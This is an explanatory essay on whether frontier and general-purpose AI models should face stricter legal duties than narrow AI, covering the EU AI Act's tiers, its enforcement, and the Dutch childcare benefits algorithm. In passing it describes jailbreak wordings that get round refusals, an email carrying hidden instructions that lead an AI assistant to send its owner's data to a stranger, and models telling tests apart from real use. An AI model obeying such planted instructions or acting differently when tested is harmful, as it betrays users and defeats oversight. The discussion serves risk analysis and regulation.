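# Whether frontier and general-purpose AI models should face stricter duties than narrow AI

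## What frontier, general-purpose and narrow AI are, and why they might be regulated differently

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) sort it into classes with different duties. For years they classified AI by its use, so a program that ranked job applicants came under employment rules and one that scored borrowers came under credit rules. More recently, legislators in the European Union and several US states have added a class for the most capable AI models, whatever they are used for. Developers of these models must take precautions that most other developers can skip, such as assessing whether the model could cause harm on a large scale. Whether the extra duties make sense depends partly on what the classes contain, and the terms for them don't have fixed meanings.

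### Narrow, general-purpose and frontier models

Narrow AI does one job, such as scoring a lender's credit applicants. The developer of such a system collects records of past borrowers, labels each by whether the person repaid, and trains a model to reproduce those labels, hoping it will also predict well for new applicants. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that having a single purpose makes a system much easier to regulate. Testers can keep some records out of training, compare the model's predictions with what happened, and calculate how often it errs and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups. Another tester with the same records should get the same results.

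The developer of a general-purpose AI model trains it on enormous quantities of text, images or other data to predict missing pieces, such as the next word in a sentence, rather than to do one specific task. To predict arbitrary text well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which turns out to be useful for much else. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford report that introduced the near-synonym "foundation model", noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 could do a passable job at many tasks that nobody had trained it for. The legal concept of general-purpose AI comes from the EU AI Act of 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms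 can build into many different products. The model is only one part of a product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software.

Some models are hard to classify as narrow or general-purpose. In a 2023 write-up of workshops on frontier regulation, Toner and Fist gave AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as their example of a narrow model. Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt models of this kind to related tasks such as predicting how proteins interact. A law that reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models has to place such models in one category or the other.

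A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. One example in April 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented as its most capable model, well ahead of its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In controlled tests, the UK's AI Security Institute observed Mythos Preview carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. The institute noted that two years earlier, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. A frontier model can therefore fall well behind the frontier within two years, even if the model itself doesn't change.

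Toner and Fist found that people in the debate used "frontier" in two senses. Some meant the most capable AI at a given time, and others meant any model above a certain level of risk. Suppose a legislature worries about models that could help a novice build a weapon. Under the first definition, the first such model drops out of the category once better ones appear, though it is no less dangerous. Under the second, it stays in, along with every later model that has the same ability, including cheap ones from small developers. Toner and Fist preferred the first definition because they thought regulation should help governments learn about what is new and poorly understood.

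Neither sense works in a statute as it stands, because a company has to be able to tell whether the law applies to its product. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why legislators often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Developers can estimate this number before training, but they can generally measure a model's capabilities only afterwards, and its risks are even harder to measure. The EU Act presumes that a model belongs in its stricter tier above 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10^26. But compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk.

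Fixed numerical thresholds also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon exceeded the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats every such threshold as a pragmatic compromise, because most risks rise gradually but a legal threshold has to be set at a specific point.

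### When a duty can apply, and to what

A law can intervene at four points in a model's life. The earliest is training, which for a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Only the developer can do much at this stage. It can test interim copies of the model and guard the weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which together make up the model) against theft.

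The company may then use the model itself, before releasing it to the public or without ever doing so, which is called internal deployment. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a developer that privately uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. A rule that applied only after public release would never cover that model.

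A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights and sell access online, which lets it monitor customers, change the model or withdraw it. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot reliably do any of these things. The last point is use by a customer. For example, a hospital might train the model further on its own records (fine-tuning) and build it into a tool for doctors.

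The other choice is whether the duty applies to a model, a use or a company. A rule about uses can bind a bank that scores borrowers with AI, but it doesn't cover a general-purpose model that is still in training. Rules about models can cover both training and release. Rules about companies can also cover practices that aren't tied to a particular model, such as how a developer guards a secret algorithm or vets staff who could sabotage its systems. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a scheme of this kind, in which a self-regulatory organisation's rules would bind every frontier developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a statute could also combine approaches by selecting developers based on the models they train and then regulating the whole firm.

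These choices also affect what a government can enforce. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, thinks governments can feasibly regulate domestic applications of AI, and often already do. He considers development at the global frontier harder to regulate because it is difficult to verify what developers are doing.

### The 2023 argument for special rules

The best-known case for treating frontier models as a separate category was made in a white paper from July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined them as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks or evading human control. Its 24 authors came from universities and research institutes, and also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft,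 companies with an obvious stake in the outcome. They did not think that the models then in use had such capabilities. Their argument was about what the next generations might be able to do, and it rests on three problems.

One reason to regulate frontier and general-purpose models differently is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills sometimes improve suddenly. The paper's examples are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though it acknowledges that researchers dispute how to interpret these jumps. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might be good at. Its abilities can also improve after release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and access to tools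 such as search engines can improve it further. The people most likely to exploit a dangerous skill may be criminals or hostile governments and are hard to identify in advance, so regulators who supervise hospitals and power stations would miss them.

Mythos Preview is a recent case that partly fits. Anthropic did not train it on security tasks; its skill at breaking into software came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this skill was a main reason the company limited access to the model. However, the AI Security Institute had been tracking a rapid rise in such abilities since 2023, so the direction was not surprising, and Anthropic found the danger before a general release. A dangerous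 capability that testers miss would be more worrying. Bengio and colleagues think this has become more likely because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Misuse is the next problem. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get round the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in an innocent-looking email that make an AI assistant reading it send its owner's data to a stranger. Even a perfectly obedient model could be misused, because harm often depends on facts the developer cannot see. Persuasive writing, for example, is useful for both company newsletters and propaganda campaigns, so a developer who blocks one will hinder the other. The paper called reliable control of powerful models a largely unsolved technical problem. Three years later, the UN (2026) similarly warned, when announcing the preliminary report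 of its scientific panel on AI, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in capabilities.

Models also spread beyond their developers. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, and running one cost far less, so many more people could afford to misuse a model than to make one. They might get access if the developer publishes the weights, a rival reproduces the model (commonly within one or two years, by the paper's estimate) or someone steals it. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMa model with approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

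Narrow models can spread too, however. Two of the paper's five examples are StyleGAN, which generates pictures of faces, and AlphaFold 2, which other researchers matched with a free version in about two years. Both are narrow by most definitions. Frontier models are especially difficult because they can spread before anyone knows what they can do. Nobody can then tell whether releasing a model was safe, and by the time they find out it may be too late to recall it.

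The authors concluded that regulation should begin during development and continue after release. They proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. Before release, developers would assess a model for dangerous capabilities and let outside experts examine it.

They deliberately left out narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidate toxic molecules after researchers redirected it towards poisons. They reasoned that someone who builds such a tool intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so ordinary law can hold that person responsible, and where it cannot, legislators should amend it. This is probably the most contestable step in the paper, because it explains why narrow models need different rules but not why those rules should be lighter.

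The authors conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, and that it might require assessing a model's dangers before knowing whether the rules applied to it. They also acknowledged that their scheme assumed powerful models would stay expensive to train, and that licences to develop frontier AI could concentrate power in the companies that held them.

### Defects that pass from one model to many products

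An older argument for duties on developers, which does not depend on catastrophe, is that one model's flaws can spread to many systems. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that almost all the best language-processing systems were adaptations of a few models, such as BERT, which Google used in its search engine. An improvement in one of those models could benefit every system built on it, and a bias or security flaw could spread to all of them. Bengio and colleagues describe this dependence on a much larger scale in 2026, with a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underlying applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of users. Even models from separate developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

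The developer is best placed to fix a fault in the model. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, observes that the developer can change the training data or teach the model to refuse a harmful request, while those who only use the system can do neither. One fix by the developer could save many customers from having to work around the same fault.

Some scholars think the danger of shared models is overstated. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using the same algorithm for every decision in a field such as hiring or lending raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. They also show that one system combining several algorithms can do at least as well as the separate algorithms would. This is a good answer to worries about unfair decisions, but it has less force against the worry that a security flaw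 in a shared model could open many unrelated products to the same attack.

Another difficulty, according to Wang and colleagues, is that many harms come from the combination of a model and the setting it is used in, so the developer often cannot foresee them. They note that telephone makers are not liable for crimes people organise by phone. But they would not excuse developers altogether, because developers keep control of core parts of the system.

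The argument from shared defects also supports stricter duties for models that many products depend on, which is a different class from the one in the 2023 paper. A cheap, moderately capable model inside thousands of products would qualify, while a frontier model with a few dozen users might not.

### The rival views and the three questions

Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and their consequences, using technical tests such as compute only for severe risks that other rules cannot practically address. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies, for example any that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. Another view is that the law should regulate models based on their dangerous capabilities, whether the model is a narrow biological one or a general-purpose one.

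Research use complicates all of these positions. Bommasani and colleagues wanted much more rigorous testing for models that affect people's lives than for research models, which they thought should carry warning labels if unfit for use. A research exemption, which frees models or institutions from duties because they serve research, makes a similar distinction. But according to the 2023 argument, a dangerous capability can arise during training, and a model can be stolen before any customer uses it. Few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so an exemption might mainly benefit the companies that can.

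The remaining questions are whether general-purpose and frontier models warrant stricter duties than narrow systems, whether models that a developer keeps for research should be exempt, and whether research exemptions leave the strongest AI in the hands of a few large companies.

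## The EU AI Act's two tiers for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act originally had no rules for general-purpose models. The April 2021 proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, based an AI system's duties on its intended purpose. ChatGPT, which became popular in late 2022, had no single purpose for a regulator to assess. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a history of such legal definitions for Aspen Digital, recount that the EU's institutions argued until the last minute about how to fit these models in. The European Parliament wanted the developers of all foundation models to make public disclosures, whatever the risk category. The Council, which represents national governments, preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct, fearing that rules would hold back young European firms. The Commission suggested tiers, with a heavier burden on the most capable models,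 and the final Act also has tiers.

### The argument over tiers in 2023

To create tiers, legislators needed a way to tell the most capable models from the rest. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a think tank's blueprint for the Act, proposed ranking models by how general their abilities were, on the theory that generality predicts risk quite well. Training compute would serve as a proxy for generality until someone found a better measure. The think tank counted about 10 providers of cutting-edge models and about 14 providers of less advanced ones. Six companies were on both lists, so there were about 18 developers in total, compared with more than 400 companies that offered generative AI systems.

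Google opposed this approach in an October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. The company wanted the law to cover general-purpose models only in high-risk applications. It also wanted a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. It argued that compute is a poor indicator of risk because more compute reliably produces a more capable model only if the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and all three keep changing. LLaMA and Mistral 7B, for example, performed surprisingly well for their size.

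Google also pointed out that a compute test would treat two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one developer checked its data for bias and errors and kept testing the model after release. Google thought regulators should look at performance instead, much as they crash-test cars rather than study how the factory made them.

The example does show that compute doesn't measure how safe a model is. But the threshold is only needed to determine which developers must test their models, and the careless developer in Google's example is just the kind that needs such a duty. Google's point about small, efficient models is stronger, because a dangerous model below the threshold could escape the rules. But Google's alternative wasn't ready. The company conceded in the paper that benchmarks were at a very early stage and that a capable model is not necessarily a risky one.

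In *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, Marcus quotes two open letters that he signed with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that only the developer of a foundation model knows its training data and safeguards well enough to deal with its risks, and that a company that adapts the model can't repair its underlying flaws. They rejected self-regulation because even one unsafe model could endanger the public.

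The letters also addressed the worry about European start-ups. Training a high-impact model cost so much that the rules would cover "fewer than 20 regulated entities in the world", each capitalised at more than $100 million, while thousands of European companies would use the models. These smaller companies wouldn't have to manage the risks if the large developers did.

Compute may still be the wrong test. Bengio admitted to Marcus in an email that the criterion was imperfect and would need refining, but he thought leaving foundation models out of the law would be far worse. The figure of 20 also holds only while training stays expensive. The final Act imposed binding duties and included a compute test, but left much of the technical detail to a voluntary code, which is closer to what Google had asked for.

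### Which models are in each tier

The lower tier covers general-purpose models that a company supplies on the EU market, whether or not it charges for them and wherever it is based. The Act's definition of these models has no numerical threshold, but the European Commission added one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

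The Commission chose training compute because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure, which is typically proportional to their product. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than other kinds of output do.

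Both parts of the test are only indications. The Commission would not count a model that only transcribes speech as general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. It takes the same view of large models that only play chess, predict the weather or generate music. Conversely, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it has a wide enough range of abilities. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will follow the guidelines when it enforces the Act.

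The Commission first consulted on a lower threshold, and its reference examples included several smaller models. It then decided that these models were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, so it raised the threshold.

The upper tier is for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure.

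The Commission treats "most advanced" in this definition as a relative standard and expects the bar to rise as models improve. The threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it through secondary legislation, though the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* notes that the figure is under review. So the Act uses roughly the two senses of "frontier" that Toner and Fist found, with a moving standard in the definition and a fixed one in the presumption. One odd result is that the developer of a new model well behind the frontier could argue that the model belongs in the lower tier, even if it is as dangerous as one that entered the upper tier two years earlier.

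A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of using 10^25 FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. Companies plan and reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer reports it to two significant figures and explains the method. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep tracking the compute it uses, because later training of the same model counts towards the total.

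The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception to the upper tier. It must provide evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced models. The upper tier's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. They end if the Commission accepts it, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

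The developer can't win an exemption from the upper tier by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. Google wanted the opposite in 2023, when it recommended benchmarks partly because they take account of safety measures. The Commission's rule seems more sensible, since a developer exempted because of its safeguards would no longer have a duty under the upper tier to maintain them.

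The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if it concludes that the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but must give new reasons.

The word "impact" seems to allow the Commission to designate a moderately capable model because many products depend on it, which is the situation where people worry about shared defects. But the presumption depends only on compute, so such a model stays in the lower tier unless officials move it.

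### The duties in each tier

Article 53 sets out the duties that apply to both tiers. The provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the market, must draw up technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. It must also give documentation to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

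These duties only partly address the problem that the open letters described, which was that companies using a model can't repair its flaws. Article 53 requires the developer to describe the model to those companies, but not to repair it. A company that learned of a flaw from the documentation might have no remedy except to switch to another model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how such a company can complain to the Commission, but it can do so only if the developer has broken the rules, and a flaw in the model is not in itself a breach of Article 53.

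Lenhart and colleagues discuss a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate students, which can be a high-risk use. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would then take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, although neither knows much about how the model works. The developer could be required to reduce the risks instead, but it can't foresee every use, and if it had to adapt the model to each high-risk setting, the result would no longer be general-purpose. That is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for every classroom use, but it is less convincing as a reason to excuse them from fixing problems such as a security flaw that affects every product built on the model.

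The two copyright duties instead protect people whose work ends up in training data, and they would make just as much sense if no model were dangerous.

Open-source developers get a partial exception. They don't have to supply the documentation if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, don't make money from it, and publish its weights along with information about its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Lenhart and colleagues see the exception as recognising that open-source development is already fairly transparent.

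The exception for open models doesn't apply in the upper tier, where open and proprietary models have the same duties. This fits the risks well, because publishing a model's weights helps outsiders study it but also makes its safeguards easier to remove.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of upper-tier models. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

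On paper, these duties match the three problems in the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation well. Evaluations can find unexpected capabilities, mitigation and incident reports address misuse, and security makes a model harder to steal and spread. The duties also last long enough. The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with the main training run and including all the developer's later work on it, so the provider has to keep assessing risks after release.

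However, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. If so, the duties are weakest when the developer knows least about what the model can do.

The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The case for a separate tier is weaker for these harms. The definition requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but as Lenhart and colleagues point out, automated systems have discriminated against people for decades. Any general-purpose model can cause bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy, whatever its training compute. It isn't clear why only developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP should have to reduce these risks, except that larger companies can better afford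 the work.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, fills in some of this detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its safety and security chapter is only for those in the upper tier. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states have confirmed that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the same duties.

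*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign at all. Companies are under some pressure to sign because the Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

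Leaving the details to a code also allowed its drafters to change the balance between risks. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission, alarmed that the Code's third version had made the assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary". Whether this was a mistake depends on the purpose of the upper tier. If it is meant to prevent catastrophes, a developer's limited testing time is probably better spent on weapons and cyberattacks, and rules about uses can deal with discrimination. But the Act's definition of systemic risk covers both kinds of risk, and the negotiators had reason to expect the Code to do the same.

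The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale risks, along with cyberattacks, manipulation, AI that escapes human control, and incidents involving nuclear, chemical or biological material.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which oversees them, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three enforcement steps. The office can require a company to hand over documents. If these are not enough, or if the scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Finally, it can order the company to comply or to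 reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding, as it does in competition cases.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph estimates that 3% would be over €9 billion for Alphabet. The Act sets higher fines for prohibited practices, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. One of these practices is social scoring, which a narrow system could easily carry out. The Act's highest fines therefore apply to certain uses of AI rather than to the development of frontier models.

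The AI Office is small for the job. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph reports that the campaign group Pour Demain thinks supervising general-purpose models will take at least 160 people by 2030. The office's work has also grown since July, when it became solely responsible for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

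Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. This is a practical argument for having tiers, because fewer than 40 safety specialists couldn't examine every general-purpose model in Europe but might be able to monitor a dozen developers. The argument holds only if the upper tier stays small, but a fixed compute threshold will cover more models as computing gets cheaper.

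The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests' title, "Simple request for information", was misleading. He infers from the requests that the office now expects companies to have worked out which tier they are in, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Providers in the upper tier received extra questions about Article 55.

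Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the safety questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

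A larger group of more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had ignored informal queries about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

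The missing summaries are some evidence for the view in the open letters that self-regulation would fall short, because publishing one is among the simplest duties in the Act. In January, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major developers seemed slow to comply, although the open-source company Hugging Face had already published detailed summaries. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company might neglect paperwork and still take care over dangerous capabilities, where an accident would also damage its own business.

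By late November the Commission was still gathering information, including more details from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which The Future Society, Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Even a model's classification depends on the developer's own estimate of its training compute, so if a developer reports a figure just under 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office needs staff who can check it.

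## Duties on narrow AI in hiring, credit and welfare

The EU had planned to start applying detailed duties to AI systems for hiring, lending and public benefits on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. In late July it postponed those duties by more than a year. If laws should be strictest where AI has already done the most harm, the EU has its priorities in the wrong order.

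### The case from present harms

Programs that rank job applicants, score borrowers and check benefit claims already help decide who gets work, credit and income, whereas the 2023 argument for regulating frontier models was mostly a forecast. Applicants usually can't choose which system assesses them, and may never learn that an employer or bank used one. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, adds that people often can't find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether it treated someone unfairly.

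Duties may also achieve more here than with general-purpose models because, as Wang and colleagues pointed out, a system with one purpose is much easier to test.

A narrow AI system can affect a great many people when a government runs it, as happened in the Netherlands. This weakens the usual argument for stricter duties on frontier models, which is that an unfair lender harms its customers one at a time, while a frontier model might help someone kill thousands of people.

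### What the algorithm did in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the entitlement later, so parents sometimes have to return money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the increasingly harsh measures the government adopted against fraud from 2011. If a parent had forgotten a signature or paid their own share late, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some families lost their homes, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

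By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The recovery operation has cost about €6.9 billion so far, including just over €1.7 billion for this compensation, according to the ministry's answers to parliament in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). These figures cover the whole affair, of which the algorithm was only one part.

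The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated a "risk classification model" that the tax authority's benefits office used from 2013. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Each month the model gave every application a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Staff then checked the 100 applications with the highest scores by hand. In the meantime, the office could withhold payment and ask the parent for evidence.

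The model selected people for checks, and officials decided what happened next. The director of the benefits office said the aim was to catch mistakes early so that parents wouldn't have to repay large sums at the end of the year.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreigners living lawfully in the country could also claim the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it scored them as riskier even if they were entitled to it. The director said that lacking citizenship could not produce a high score by itself. Staff also couldn't see which indicators had raised a score, so they received cases without knowing what was suspicious about them.

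Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using nationality in this way was discriminatory and unnecessary. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data.

At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 8,400 from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, and some of those families presumably came to no harm. This estimate is rough, partly because the benefits office also said it tried to check every application scoring above 0.8. Still, the model probably didn't select most of the 43,753 victims. Amnesty International itself describes the model as a small but important part of the affair.

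Most of the damage came from what officials did after a check. They could label a parent a fraudster however minor the error. If a parent with that label owed more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without investigating, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

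Some of the harm came from how staff and software interacted. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe) describes a list of people whom the tax authority suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged anything involving a person on the list, and until 2019 the authority also used the list to train and test those models, so earlier suspicions led to new ones. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. In another part of the authority, debt collectors misread a checkbox that meant "needs further assessment" as proof of fraud, and so denied people payment plans.

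Stricter duties on the model would therefore not have prevented the affair, because the repayment rules would have ruined families however they were chosen for checking. But a proper test before 2013 could have found the citizenship indicator, which the benefits office didn't remove until October 2018. Rotterdam also used a model to score welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained it and found that it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. Some of the people it flagged lost their benefits over small errors.

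The cost of the Dutch affair can be compared with the threshold in US state laws on frontier models, which treat about a billion dollars of damage from one incident as catastrophic. The affair was not a single incident, and the algorithm was responsible for only part of it, but it suggests that rules for narrow systems address more than minor unfairness.

### The EU's duties on high-risk systems

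The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. Annex III includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 a company must classify its system before putting it on the market, and human involvement does not affect the classification. A system like the Dutch one would probably count as high-risk, even though officials made the final decisions.

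FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the main duties for such systems. The provider must have a risk management system to identify the ways the AI could harm people, reduce those risks and repeat both steps while the AI is in use. The Act also requires the training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Under that rule, someone would have had to ask whether the "incorrect" applications in the Dutch model's training data reflected parents' mistakes or officials' suspicions.

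The provider must also write technical documentation and design the system to log events automatically, so that an investigator can trace what happened. People using the system must be able to oversee it, which includes understanding its limits and overruling it. The Dutch officials could overrule the model, but they had little basis for doing so because they couldn't see how it produced its results.

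The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider must have a quality management system (written procedures for tasks such as design and testing). Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check compliance with all these requirements. For hiring and credit systems, providers can do the assessment themselves, which is cheaper but less reliable.

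### A small CV-ranking system and a chat model compared

Suppose a start-up with five employees trains a system on 20,000 old job applications to rank new ones. A much larger company trains a chat model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold for the Act's upper tier, and millions of people use it. The table compares their duties under the Act as written.

| Duty | CV-ranking system | Chat model in the lower tier |
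|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Assess and reduce risks to applicants throughout the system's life | None |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | Publish a summary of the training content |
| Documentation | Document the system in detail and give employers instructions | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it |
| Logging | Keep automatic records | None |
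| Human oversight | Let employers' staff understand and overrule the rankings | None |
| Accuracy | Reach a level suitable for ranking applicants | None |
| Quality management | Maintain written procedures | None |
| Conformity assessment | Complete one before sale | None |
| Copyright | No special duty | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law |

The chat model's developer also has to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, but the start-up has stricter duties, even though it might have used a millionth of the computing power. The Act's high-risk rules depend on how much a mistake could harm someone, not on how powerful the system is. A bad ranking can keep an applicant from getting a job, while most bad answers from a chat model waste a few minutes of the user's time.

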